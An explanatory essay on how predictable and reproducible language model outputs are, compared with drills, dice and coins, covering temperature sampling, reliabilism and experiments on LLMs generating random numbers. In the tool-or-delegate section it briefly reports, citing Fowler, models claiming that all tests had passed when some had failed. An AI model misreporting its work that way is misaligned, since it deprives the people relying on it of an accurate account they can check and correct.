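# Predictability and reproducibility of AI outputs compared with engineering tools and random devices

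## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting how the text so far is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They often give different answers when someone sends the same request twice, and people disagree about whether such a program can count as a dependable tool.

Suppose each of three devices repeats a job. A power drill with an 8 mm bit makes two holes in a pine board, both about 8 mm wide, as the carpenter knew they would be. A twenty-sided die comes up 14 and then 3. Nobody could have predicted either roll, but anyone could have said beforehand that each number from 1 to 20 had a one in twenty chance. A language model summarises the same contract twice in different words. Both summaries may be right, or one may leave out the termination fee.

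Some people argue that a tool has a known outcome and even a die has known limits, but no user of a language model can list what it might write or how likely each output is. Others reply that a model has odds too, because the program computes a probability for each possible next word at every step. Much of the disagreement comes from people using words like "predictable", "deterministic" and "reliable" loosely and often interchangeably.

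### Deterministic, repeatable, reproducible, predictable, reliable

A device is deterministic if it always gives exactly the same output for the same complete input and internal state. A pocket calculator is an easy case, but language models are harder to classify because it is not obvious what their complete input is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, notes that all the small routines in a model's calculation are deterministic, and that the server's whole pass through the model can be called deterministic too, yet users get varying results. This happens because a server handles many people's requests at once, and the size of the group (the batch) that a request lands in can change the answer, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. The server can therefore be called deterministic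 if the whole batch counts as the input, but not if only one user's message does.

A deterministic device can still be hard to predict. For example, an online card game may compute each shuffle from a single starting number, called the seed. The same seed always gives the same shuffle, but a player who doesn't know the seed can't predict which cards will come up.

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (OIML, 2012), a glossary from a joint committee of eight international organisations, gives official definitions of "repeatable" and "reproducible" for metrology, the science of measurement. Both words refer to precision, which means how closely the results agree when someone measures the same or similar objects again under specified conditions. For repeatability, the procedure, operators, instrument, operating conditions and place all stay the same, and the measurements follow one another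 within a short time. For reproducibility, the place, operators and instruments change. Intermediate precision falls between the two. The procedure and place stay the same, but the measurements span a longer period and may involve new operators or a fresh calibration.

The International Association of Geoanalysts' *Precision* illustrates these terms with a laboratory that analyses a test material by X-ray. If the laboratory repeats the analysis over one afternoon, the spread of its results measures repeatability. If it continues for six months, the spread measures intermediate precision. If ten other laboratories analyse the same material, the spread of their results measures reproducibility. The association warns that the afternoon figure can mislead, since it will look best only because so little has changed. Similarly, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in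 LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the processors that run a language model, can make significant differences to its responses, which an operator who tests on one machine for one afternoon won't see.

Both properties come in degrees, unlike determinism, which a device either has or lacks. Metrologists usually express them as a spread, such as a standard deviation. The drill's two holes are not identical to the last thousandth of a millimetre, but they are close enough for the carpenter's work.

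One can compare two hole widths by subtracting one from the other, but there is no equally obvious way to say how close two contract summaries are. Metrologists have met a version of this problem too. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) keeps both terms and adds a chapter on nominal properties, such as colour or blood group, which have no natural order. Anyone who calls a language model repeatable therefore has to say what counts as agreement, such as the same characters, the same meaning or only the same verdict of right or wrong. A model may do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

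Agreement between results also does not make them correct. A clock that stopped at ten past four gives perfectly repeatable readings, but they are right only twice a day. The clock lacks accuracy, which OIML defines as closeness to the true value. Some steady errors can be corrected, as when the owner of a clock that is always exactly five minutes fast subtracts five minutes.

AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, can be consistent without being correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes, among other consistency scores, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task in which the agent succeeds. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

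Predictability is how well someone can say beforehand what a device will do or when it will fail. It depends on who is predicting and what they want to know. For a single throw of a fair twenty-sided die, the best possible guess is right 5% of the time. The number of twenties in 10,000 throws is very predictable. It should be about 500, and it will fall between roughly 457 and 543 in about 95% of such series.

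*Predictable Artificial Intelligence (2023)* defines an AI system's predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. The exact output is often the wrong thing to try to predict. In one of the paper's examples, a company asks a model for a marketing speech. The company wants the wording to surprise it, but would like to know in advance whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and sell the product.

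The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is. Two more depend on both factors together in a fairly simple way, and the last two show patterns that are much harder to capture, if there are any. The average doesn't show that the owner of the car that fails in fog can leave it at home on foggy days, while the owner of either of the last two has no such rule to follow.

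Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines reliability as the probability of performing as required over a time interval, under given conditions. These conditions include the environment, the level of stress and the maintenance. A companion entry, still in preparation, defines reliability as an ability and allows other units for the interval, such as operating cycles or distance run. For a language model, the natural unit is the number of requests.

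A claim that something is "99% reliable" is incomplete unless it states what the thing is required to do, for how long and in what circumstances. Of these, the requirement matters most. Players need a die to vary, so one that landed on the same number every throw would be perfectly repeatable but useless for the game. A contract summary has to be correct and complete, but its wording may vary.

### How a language model writes

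A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary, the fixed list of all the tokens it can produce, commonly runs to tens of thousands of entries or more. The program takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that the token is a likely continuation. A formula known as the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

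pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The exponential function turns every score into a positive number, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which the operator (or sometimes the user) sets. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

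Suppose that only two tokens are possible, "yes" with a score of 3 and "no" with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so "yes" has a probability of 20.1 / 22.8, or 88%. At temperature 0.5 the formula divides both scores by 0.5, which doubles them to 6 and 2. The exponentials become about 403.4 and 7.4, and the probability of "yes" rises to 98%. Lowering the temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and raising it narrows the gap. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program always takes the token with the highest score.

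| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" | Chance that two separate runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 96% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is a simple measure of repeatability, which improves as the temperature falls. Whether accuracy also improves depends on the question. If the correct answer is "no", this model is right 12% of the time at temperature 1, 2% at temperature 0.5 and never at temperature zero, where it always gives the same answer. The last row assumes that the scores are the same on every run, but on a shared server they may vary because of the batches described above.

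Replies are usually longer than one token. After each draw, the program adds the chosen token to the text and computes new scores from the result, so a single early draw can change the rest of the reply. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge can carry a ten-tonne lorry. If the first token is "yes", the next tokens will tend to be ones that usually follow a "yes", such as the start of a reason why the bridge is strong enough. If the first token had been "no", the same procedure would probably have produced a warning. The reply also becomes part of the text the model uses to answer the next question, so two conversations that began with the same words can drift further apart with every turn.

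The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities at each step. If three tokens in a row have probabilities of 0.88, 0.9 and 0.7, that exact sequence comes up about 55% of the time, and the probability keeps falling as the reply gets longer. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can do this calculation for a given reply. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of just ten tokens, too many for anyone to go through and add up the probabilities of the false ones. Dice don't have this problem, because the outcomes players care about are the faces themselves, whose probabilities are known.

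### Five questions to ask of any device

Engineers in safety-critical fields use more than one measure of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, and drew from it four dimensions of reliability: whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it keeps working when conditions change, whether it can detect when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. The five questions below partly overlap with these dimensions but also apply to drills and dice. A device may do well on some questions and badly on others.

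1. Can anyone list its possible outcomes? For the twenty-sided die the list has twenty entries. For the drill it includes a clean hole, a split board and a broken bit. For a language model the answer depends on the description: the list of possible texts is far too long to read, while "correct" and "incorrect" make a list of two.

2. Does anyone know how often each outcome occurs? A loaded die still has twenty faces, but a player who doesn't know about the loading has the wrong odds for them.

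3. Is there a limit to the worst harm? A device can have a splendid average and still be unacceptable. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for this reason, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look good in an average. The limit may also come from outside the device, as when a casino caps the bets on a throw.

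4. Does it stay the same over time? Drill bits wear down. In measurement, OIML uses "instrumental drift" for a change in readings that comes from the instrument itself and has nothing to do with any change in the thing it measures. An online AI service drifts when its behaviour changes although its name and the user's request have stayed the same, for instance because the company has updated the model.

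5. Can the user tell when it will fail? A drill motor that starts to smoke gives fair warning. A model can give a warning of sorts by stating how confident it is, but the statement helps only if answers given with 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* takes the case of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and argues that the important thing is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure before the robot set out, rather than whether someone can explain it afterwards.

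## Arguments over whether a tool must give the same result every time

People who argue about whether a language model is a tool mostly agree that its answers vary and that some are wrong, but they draw different conclusions. Some say that a tool, by definition, gives the same result every time, while others treat variation as an ordinary engineering problem. Some philosophers care only about how often a source is right. Others think a model is more like an assistant than a tool.

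### Repetition as part of the definition

In online discussions the argument often starts with a hammer. Someone who hits a nail knows what will happen, and knows that it will happen again next time. A chatbot's user knows neither. As an argument with premises, it runs:

1. A tool gives the same known result whenever someone uses it in the same way.
2. A language model does not.
3. So a language model is not a tool.

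The claim that language models give varying results is roughly true of chatbots as people ordinarily use them. The claim that a tool must give the same result every time is doubtful. Taken strictly, it excludes drills, because they make slightly different holes and occasionally split a board. It also excludes dice, even though they do exactly what a board game needs. A looser version would require only that results be close enough to what the user expected. A drill meets that requirement, but people have to measure whether a language model does.

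The strict definition is also too broad. An operator who set the temperature to zero and controlled the batch might get the same contract summary every time, but one that omits the termination fee. The model would then meet the strict definition of a tool, but the person relying on the summary would be no better off.

The deeper worry seems to be that users don't know the range of possible results. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many times the letter T occurs in "colonialism", and it answers two, when there are none. Someone with access to the model's probabilities could have looked up the chance of "two", but only if they had thought to check that answer. Long answers have too many possible wordings to check them all.

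Some jobs do need exact repetition. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein, in *On variability* (2026), quotes an executive at a banking software company who insists that a $10 transfer must be $10 and not $9.99. Programmers make similar demands of their own tools. They dislike "flaky" tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next although nothing has changed, and some of them work to make compilers produce files identical to the last bit. These demands come from the job, however, and other jobs, such as summarizing a contract, have many acceptable results.

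### Variation as something engineers plan for

Programmers may be unusual in expecting exact repetition. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, the software developer Martin Fowler (2025) recalls hearing early in his career that digital electronics was unique in having no concept of tolerances. Structural engineers allow for factors they can't measure, and process engineers allow for workers who are sometimes forgetful or careless. Fowler suggests that language models may make software more like the rest of engineering in this respect.

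One argument is that a tool need not give the same result every time to be useful. Everything engineers work with varies, but they still build dependable things because they know roughly how much it varies and leave room for that. By this reasoning, variation in a model's output would not rule out using it, provided its users can also tell roughly how much it varies and allow for it.

In an interview for The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AI will change software engineering*, Fowler says that his wife, a structural engineer, mostly knows the properties of wood, concrete and steel, but still designs for the worst case and adds more than the calculation requires. He calls this extra a tolerance, though "safety margin" is the more usual term. Strictly, a tolerance is an acceptable range, such as 8 mm give or take a tenth for the drill's hole. The die's tolerance applies to its shape, not to the results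 of its throws.

The comparison is harder to apply to a model. Engineers can leave a sensible margin for steel because people have tested a great deal of it. According to Fowler, programmers still have to work out how large the tolerances for language models should be. He expects some "noticeable crashes", especially in security, because people leave too little margin. A margin also requires a quantity that someone can increase. Engineers can make a beam thicker so that it carries more than the expected load, but a contract summary has no obvious equivalent to thickness.

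Users can at least check how much a model's answers vary. Fowler advises anyone who asks a model for a number to ask at least three times, and not to use a model for a calculation that an ordinary program can do exactly. Answers of 40, 41 and 75 would be a reason not to rely on any one of them. Three answers of 40 would be more reassuring, but the model might be making the same mistake each time.

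Vivek Haldar compared language models to compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, and readers objected that compilers are deterministic. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, he replies that all of engineering consists of combining unreliable parts into reliable systems. He points out that ordinary computers are also unpredictable in many ways, such as when a program clears unused memory or in what order parallel tasks run.

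A language model's answers vary, which sets it apart from most of Haldar's examples. The timing of a memory clean-up also varies, but designers take care that it doesn't change the program's answer. Haldar recommends checking a model's answers with clear specifications, tests and human review. He notes that this is especially easy in programming, because people can run the code and see whether it does what they wanted. Someone with a contract summary would have to read the contract to find out whether the summary left out a termination fee.

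Hochstein's defence of variation draws instead on a newer view of workplace safety, that no procedure covers every case and people keep things safe by adapting. It contrasts with an older view that a written procedure describes the safe way to do a job and departures from it cause accidents. Technology companies still keep engineers on call despite their elaborate automation because people have to handle the cases that procedures miss. Hochstein sees something similar in language models, because human readers judged their output to be better when randomness was added to the choice of words. He doubts that the models will ever be deterministic.

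The parallel is loose. An engineer departs from the procedure because she has noticed something unusual, but the program draws at random whether or not anything unusual has happened. Hochstein himself does not think models have people's capacity to adapt. Operators can already switch off the random draw, so his prediction is partly about which settings they will prefer.

### Reliability as a success rate

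Another approach is to judge a source only by how often it is right. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. This view is known as process reliabilism. Someone who has a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, because close looks produce true beliefs more often. The process does not have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false, and Goldman thought it a mistake to expect a precise threshold for how reliable it must be. The believer also does not have to be able to explain why the belief is justified.

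Goldman was writing about beliefs, but the argument also applies to tools. People need a source of information to be right often enough. A process can be that reliable even if its wording varies and no one can follow its steps. So people may be justified in relying on a language model if its success rate is high enough for the job.

A tool can be judged by how often it succeeds at its task. A drill's success rate is the share of holes that fall within tolerance. Two correct summaries in different words both count as successes, while a stopped clock fails even though it always shows the same time. A die is an excellent way to choose at random who goes first, but anyone who used one to answer true-or-false questions would be right only half the time.

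In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that a researcher is justified in believing a computer simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, even though it takes too many steps for any person to check them all. They call this view computational reliabilism and illustrate it with Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if an unreliable machine produced it by luck.

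Durán and Formanek ask for more than Goldman did, because they want researchers to have reasons for thinking that a method is reliable. They list four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program correctly solves the equations behind it and that its results match the real world
- robustness analysis, which means seeing whether differently built models give the same result
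- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own

Researchers can validate a language model's contract summaries by comparing them with those of experienced lawyers. Verification is more difficult because there are no equations whose solution is the right summary. A history of success is evidence of a model's reliability only while the model stays the same.

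Durán has since extended the theory to algorithms in general. His *Beyond transparency* (2025) treats reliability as a propensity to be right in most cases, not merely a good record so far. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) ties reliability to a particular task. Under its definition, a reliable process gives people defeasible reasons to use its outputs in decisions, meaning reasons that later evidence can overturn.

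### The generality problem

A success rate belongs to a type of event, because a single event either succeeds or fails. Goldman noticed that describing the type too narrowly or too broadly causes problems. A process described so narrowly that it happens only once must have a success rate of 0% or 100%, while the rate for a very broadly described process combines good and bad cases.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, turned this into the best-known objection to Goldman's theory. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. The process that produced her belief can be described as eyesight, which is fairly reliable, as recognising a maple by its leaf shape, which is more reliable, or as identifying a tree through a solid obstruction (the window glass), which is usually unreliable. We can't use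 the theory to judge whether her belief is justified until we know which description counts.

Conee and Feldman want a general rule for choosing the description, because choosing case by case would let people reach whatever verdict they already favoured. They find no rule that works. Everyday categories such as "a quick glance" are too broad, because a glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the garden but not to know how many leaves it has. Psychology doesn't settle the choice either, because it offers several categories for the same event.

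The narrowest possible description of a process fails too, because it can make bad reasoning count as reliable. Conee and Feldman imagine a man who counts certain notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves that look like this, then his process, described narrowly enough, is perfectly reliable, even though his reasoning is nonsense. A language model that gets a test question right because of an accident in the question's wording would also count as reliable under such a narrow description.

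None of this matters for a fair twenty-sided die. The same throw can be described as left-handed, as made on a Tuesday or as landing on felt, but the chance of a twenty is 5% under each description. The drill is an intermediate case. Its results differ between pine, oak and concrete, but there are only a few such materials, and the carpenter can usually see which one is being drilled.

A success rate is much harder to interpret for a model that accepts any request. A summary of a 60-page lease with handwritten changes can be counted among a language model's answers, its summaries of legal documents, or its summaries of leases like that one, and the success rates for these groups may be very different. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, contrasts this with a coin toss, which involves no mix of tasks. He cites results from *A Hierarchical Imprecise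 Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who asked equal numbers of both kinds would see a success rate of about 73%, which doesn't match the model's performance on either set. Newer models score higher on many tests, but a higher average doesn't remove such gaps.

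Even a single question may be too broad a category. Zhao also cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning altered the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

Michael Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem, so the problem gives no special reason to reject reliabilism. Conee answers in *The specificity of the generality problem* that some theories escape it. Juan Comesaña has suggested that the right description of the process behind a belief depends on what the believer bases the belief on, a proposal that *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) examines. On this approach, someone who accepts a summary after looking up the clauses it cites uses a different process from someone who accepts it because it reads well.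 None of these replies has won general agreement.

People deciding whether to use a model may not need a rule that covers every belief. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) recommends settling on a description of what the model does before looking at its results. If a model looks up medical records and guidelines but its makers describe it as answering medical questions reliably, people may use it for questions that require a fresh measurement of the patient. A description such as "answering from these records with these checks" makes that mistake less likely. Zhao likewise wants reliability claims to name the users, the version and the conditions of use, including the operational profile. In his hypothetical example, a company accepts a customer-service model for billing disputes only if tests show, with 95% confidence, that serious failures will occur in fewer than 2.5%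 of conversations.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that the description must include the person reading the output. They discuss a rescue robot whose screen might display "door, 100%". A newcomer may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. The same output is then part of an unreliable process for the newcomer and a reliable one for the other person. They also argue that the required success rate should depend on what is morally at stake.

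Fixing the description makes a success rate meaningful, but the rate then covers only cases that fit the description. This limit matters more for a model than for a drill. A carpenter who hits a hidden steel plate notices at once, but someone who gives a model an unsuitable contract may not notice, because the summary can read as well as any other.

### Tool or delegate

A carpenter decides where every hole goes, but people who use language models often leave more decisions to the machine. Fowler says the programmers he knows who get the most out of these models let them read and edit code files directly to carry out tasks.

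An employer who asks an assistant for a summary doesn't expect the same wording twice. She looks for someone competent, explains what she wants and checks the work more carefully when mistakes would be serious. If a model does the same kind of work under the same kind of instructions, perhaps people should judge it the same way, and treat variation in its output as no more of a defect than variation in an assistant's.

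Fowler thinks there is decent reason to compare a model to a junior colleague, but he has also seen models produce reports that all tests had passed when some had failed. He says the personnel department would soon be involved if a junior engineer did that. An employer can warn, retrain or dismiss a human assistant, who usually cares about keeping the job. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for a model.

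Philosophers approach the question by distinguishing between relying on something and trusting someone. Trust in people, Annette Baier writes in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this passage and contrasts such trust with reliance on an alarm clock, whose owner may be disappointed when it breaks but not betrayed.

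Drills and dice, like alarm clocks, cannot betray the people who rely on them. A player who loses money to a loaded die may well feel betrayed by the person who loaded it. Those who regard a model as a tool can likewise attribute any betrayal over a bad contract summary to the people who made, sold or recommended the model. Who is legally responsible is a separate question.

Most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, as Ferrario (2025) notes, but they disagree about what that factor is and whether an AI system could have it. Karen Jones held that people can trust only things that have wills. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* summarizes this view as saying that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Opponents of trusting AI can cite the exclusion of machinery, while defenders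 can cite the inclusion of artificial agents. They disagree about whether a language model is an agent with anything like a will.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives one reason for describing models in terms usually reserved for minds. A doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case needs to know whether it has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together. Purely mechanical descriptions apply equally to an accurate diagnosis and a ludicrous one, so they don't help her tell the two apart. This argument is about competence, but trust usually requires more, since a human doctor might understand a disease perfectly and not care about the patient.

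Some researchers take intermediate views. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues classify these models as "multifunctional computational cognitive artifacts", which treats them as things people make and use, but for many different jobs. In *On trusting chatbots*, P.D. Magnus compares how people judge more familiar sources of information and concludes that chatbots pose a new problem.

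Calling a model a delegate would not by itself justify checking it less. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes people who monitor others and never let them prove themselves as relying on them without trusting them. An employer who checks every line of every summary a model writes is likewise relying on it without trusting it, even if she calls it a delegate.

### The evidence each position needs

Anyone who defines a tool by its repeatable results has to show that ordinary tools are consistent enough to be distinguished from language models. That requires measuring how much results vary for drills and dice as well as for models. It would also help to know how much harm comes from the variation itself, and how much from errors that would occur even if a model always answered the same question the same way.

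For the engineering view, the most useful evidence would be how much a model's answers to the same request vary, and the share of bad answers that checks catch. Those checks have to catch mistakes that the model makes every time, because repeating the request won't reveal them.

Reliabilists need counts of how often a model succeeds at a type of task specified in advance, when given requests like those people actually send. They need new counts when the model changes.

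Those who see a model as a delegate need to know whether it reports its own failures honestly, follows its instructions and improves after correction. If they also want to say that people can trust it in Baier's sense, they need to argue that it is capable of betraying someone, and no success rate could show that.

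## Measurements of tools, dice and coins, and of language models asked to act as dice

Engineers routinely measure how much a tool's results vary, and statisticians and gaming regulators have done the same for coins and dice. Researchers have recently begun testing language models similarly, by asking them to flip coins, roll dice or pick random numbers. The results are unusually easy to compare because everyone agrees on the correct odds.

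### How much a tool may vary

Suppose a workshop drills holes that should be 10.00 mm wide, and its customer will accept anything from 9.95 to 10.05 mm. The tolerance is 0.05 mm either way. The workshop measures a large number of holes and finds that they average 10.00 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.0125 mm. To express how comfortably the holes fit within the limits, engineers use the process capability index, or Cpk:

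Cpk = (distance from the mean to the nearer limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

Here Cpk is 0.05 / 0.0375, or 1.33, so the limits lie four standard deviations from the mean. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the mean is 10.00 mm, about 63 holes in a million will fall outside the limits.

The formula uses the nearer limit because a process can be repeatable but inaccurate. If the average hole diameter rises to 10.02 mm and the spread stays the same, the average is only 0.03 mm below the upper limit. Cpk drops to 0.8, and about 8,200 holes in a million come out too wide.

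These figures depend on the estimated standard deviation, which a workshop that measured just 30 holes could easily underestimate by a tenth or more. If the true standard deviation were 13% higher than the estimate, about 400 holes in a million would be bad instead of 63. The normal curve also describes only small everyday errors, so it can't be used to estimate how often a bit will snap.

Engineers allow for unusually heavy loads and unusually weak parts with a safety factor, which is the load that would break a part divided by the greatest load it should carry in use. A hook that breaks at five tonnes and is rated for one has a safety factor of 5. The extra strength that Fowler's wife designs into her structures serves this purpose. Engineers choose larger factors when they know less about the material or the load, or when a failure could kill someone.

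A die roll has an exact target, as a drilled hole does, but the target applies only to many rolls taken together.

### Why casinos know the odds of their dice

A casino can control the quality of its dice but not how they land. The Queensland Office of Liquor and Gaming Regulation's *Casino dice minimum technical requirements* (2024) allow an error of 0.0006 inch (about 0.015 mm) either way, less than a third of what the customer above would accept in a drilled hole. The dice must have their weight spread evenly and be transparent enough that anyone looking through one can see the backs of the markings on the opposite face, which would make an added weight hard to hide. Manufacturers must submit all new casino dice to the regulator for approval.

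Drilling six spots into one face of a die removes more material than drilling one into the opposite face. The South Dakota Legislature's *Dice -- Physical characteristics* requires manufacturers to fill each hole with a compound that weighs as much as the cellulose removed. The spots must also be equally deep to within 0.0004 inch. The Kansas Racing and Gaming Commission's *Dice specifications* has nearly the same rules and requires casinos to submit a picture and a sample for approval before the dice are used. For pai gow, a game played with domino-like tiles, Kansas accepts an accuracy of 0.004 inch, perhaps because the dice only determine the order in which players receive their tiles.

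Dice used to be much less regular. UC Davis' *It's Not How You Play the Game* describes a study of 110 carefully dated dice from the Netherlands by the anthropologists Jelmer Eerkens and Alex de Voogt. Those from Roman times vary greatly in shape and size, and many Roman dice were visibly lopsided. Around 1450, makers began to standardise the shape and arrange the numbers so that opposite faces add up to seven. Eerkens suggests that gamblers had started to think of a throw as chance rather than fate, though mass production may explain some of the change. A Roman player could list the six possible outcomes but would have had much less idea than a modern player of how likely each was.

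Small biases are hard to notice without a great many throws. In 1894 the British biologist W. F. Raphael Weldon reported the results of rolling twelve dice 26,306 times (summarised in Dimitriadis, 2013, *Windows of predictability in dice motion*). Fives and sixes made up 33.77% of the results, 0.44 percentage points above the 33.33% expected from fair dice. Over more than 315,000 individual results, luck alone would typically shift the figure by only about 0.08 percentage points. Labby automated the experiment and repeated it in 2009, and the results were close to those of fair dice.

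Even a perfectly symmetrical die doesn't have exactly equal odds when thrown by hand. Strzalko, Grabski and colleagues (2011), in *How Chaotic (or Random) Is the Dice Throw?*, modelled the throw using Newton's laws of motion, which are deterministic. Anyone who could set the die's starting position, speed and spin precisely enough could therefore predict how it would land. Nobody can do this in practice, because a tiny difference at the start can change the result. But a real die bounces only a few times before it runs out of energy, too few to remove all influence of how it started. In the model, it was more likely to land on the face that started lowest than on any other. The odds became equal only for throws with far more spin and many more bounces than a hand can produce.

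Inside Science's *Dice Rolls are Not Completely Random* (2012) reports that a die thrown with the 1 on top is slightly more likely to show a 1. This is equivalent to finding that a die is more likely to come to rest on its original bottom face, since a cube resting on that face shows its original top face. Tomasz Kapitaniak, one of the researchers, told the magazine that he did not know how a gambler could use the effect in a casino.

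### Counting 350,757 coin flips

People have measured this kind of bias directly in coins. In 2007, the mathematicians Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery predicted that a flipped coin would land on the side it started on about 51% of the time. A coin flipped by hand usually wobbles, which keeps the starting side facing up for slightly more of the flight.

To test this, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, had 48 people film themselves flipping 44 kinds of coin a total of 350,757 times, some in sessions of up to 12 hours. The coins landed on the starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8% of the time. An earlier set of 40,000 flips had been too small to establish whether coins favor that side.

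The share of flips that landed on the side that started on top ranged from 48.7% to 60.1% across people, and people's bias tended to shrink as they flipped more coins. Heads came up 50.0% of the time overall, so the flip is fair to anyone who doesn't know which side started on top. Someone who knows and bets on that side at even odds would win about 1.5 cents per dollar on average.

People know the odds of a casino die because a manufacturer built it to have those odds and a regulator checked it. They also know from very large numbers of recorded throws how far such objects deviate from the ideal. This knowledge is approximate, and it reflects how people throw the objects as well as the objects themselves.

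Electronic random number generators go through a similar process. They turn physical noise, such as small fluctuations in a circuit, into ones and zeros for uses such as making encryption keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard SP 800-90B (2018) describes how to test the noise source. The manufacturer has to explain why the noise should be unpredictable. Testers then examine a million consecutive outputs. They also restart the device 1,000 times and take 1,000 outputs after each restart, to check whether the outputs tend to begin the same way.

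From these data they estimate the min-entropy, a measure of how hard the next output is to guess. It equals −log₂(p), where p is the probability of the most likely output. A fair bit has a min-entropy of 1, and a bit that comes up as a one 60% of the time has about 0.74. A biased source can still be acceptable, because engineers who know about the bias can compensate by collecting more bits. The device must also keep testing itself while in use. With a common setting, a source of supposedly fair bits raises an alarm if it produces the same bit 21 times in a row. The chance of such a run starting at any given bit is about one in a million.

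### Asking a language model for one random number

The closest equivalent for a language model is to ask it for a single random result in a new conversation, record the answer, and repeat this several hundred times. The model can't see its earlier answers, so they don't affect the next one, just as a die's earlier throws don't affect its next throw.

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to generate random results from 15 named probability distributions, each of which specifies the possible results and how likely they are. The distributions included a lopsided coin that gives a 1 on 70% of flips and the normal distribution. For each distribution, they collected 1,000 separate answers from each model and ran a statistical test that a perfect random number generator would fail only about 1% of the time.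 Ten of the 11 models failed all 15 tests, and the remaining model passed one.

The models did somewhat better when Zhao and colleagues asked for all 1,000 numbers in a single reply. The best model passed six of the 15 tests, and the median model passed one. In a long reply, a model can use the numbers already on the list to balance the ones that follow, whereas the proportions of dice rolls even out in the long run without any such correction.

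Language models' failure to choose at random also affects ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each and to place the correct answer at random among A, B, C and D. One model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, put the correct answer at C 54.6% of the time and at A only 4.5%. A student who knew no medicine could score about 55% by always answering C.

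The chi-square test measures how far this is from chance. For each position, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. C should have had 250 correct answers but had 546, so C alone contributes 296² / 250, or about 350. With random placement, the total for all four positions would exceed 11.3 one time in a hundred.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and made 100 calls at each setting. With a true random device, the share of 1s would rise steadily with the requested probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always answered 0 when the requested probability was below 50% and 1 when it was above. Asked for 1s 45% of the time, it gave them 2% of the time. Raising the temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference, and the seven other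 models tested behaved in much the same way. Always giving the likelier answer makes sense when someone wants a best guess, but not when they want a random draw.

Asking for ten answers in one reply brought the overall share of 1s closer to the target, but the results were too regular. If each answer has a 15% chance of being a 1, a set of ten should contain no 1s about 20% of the time and three or more about 18% of the time. Most of the models gave sets with exactly one 1 far too often.

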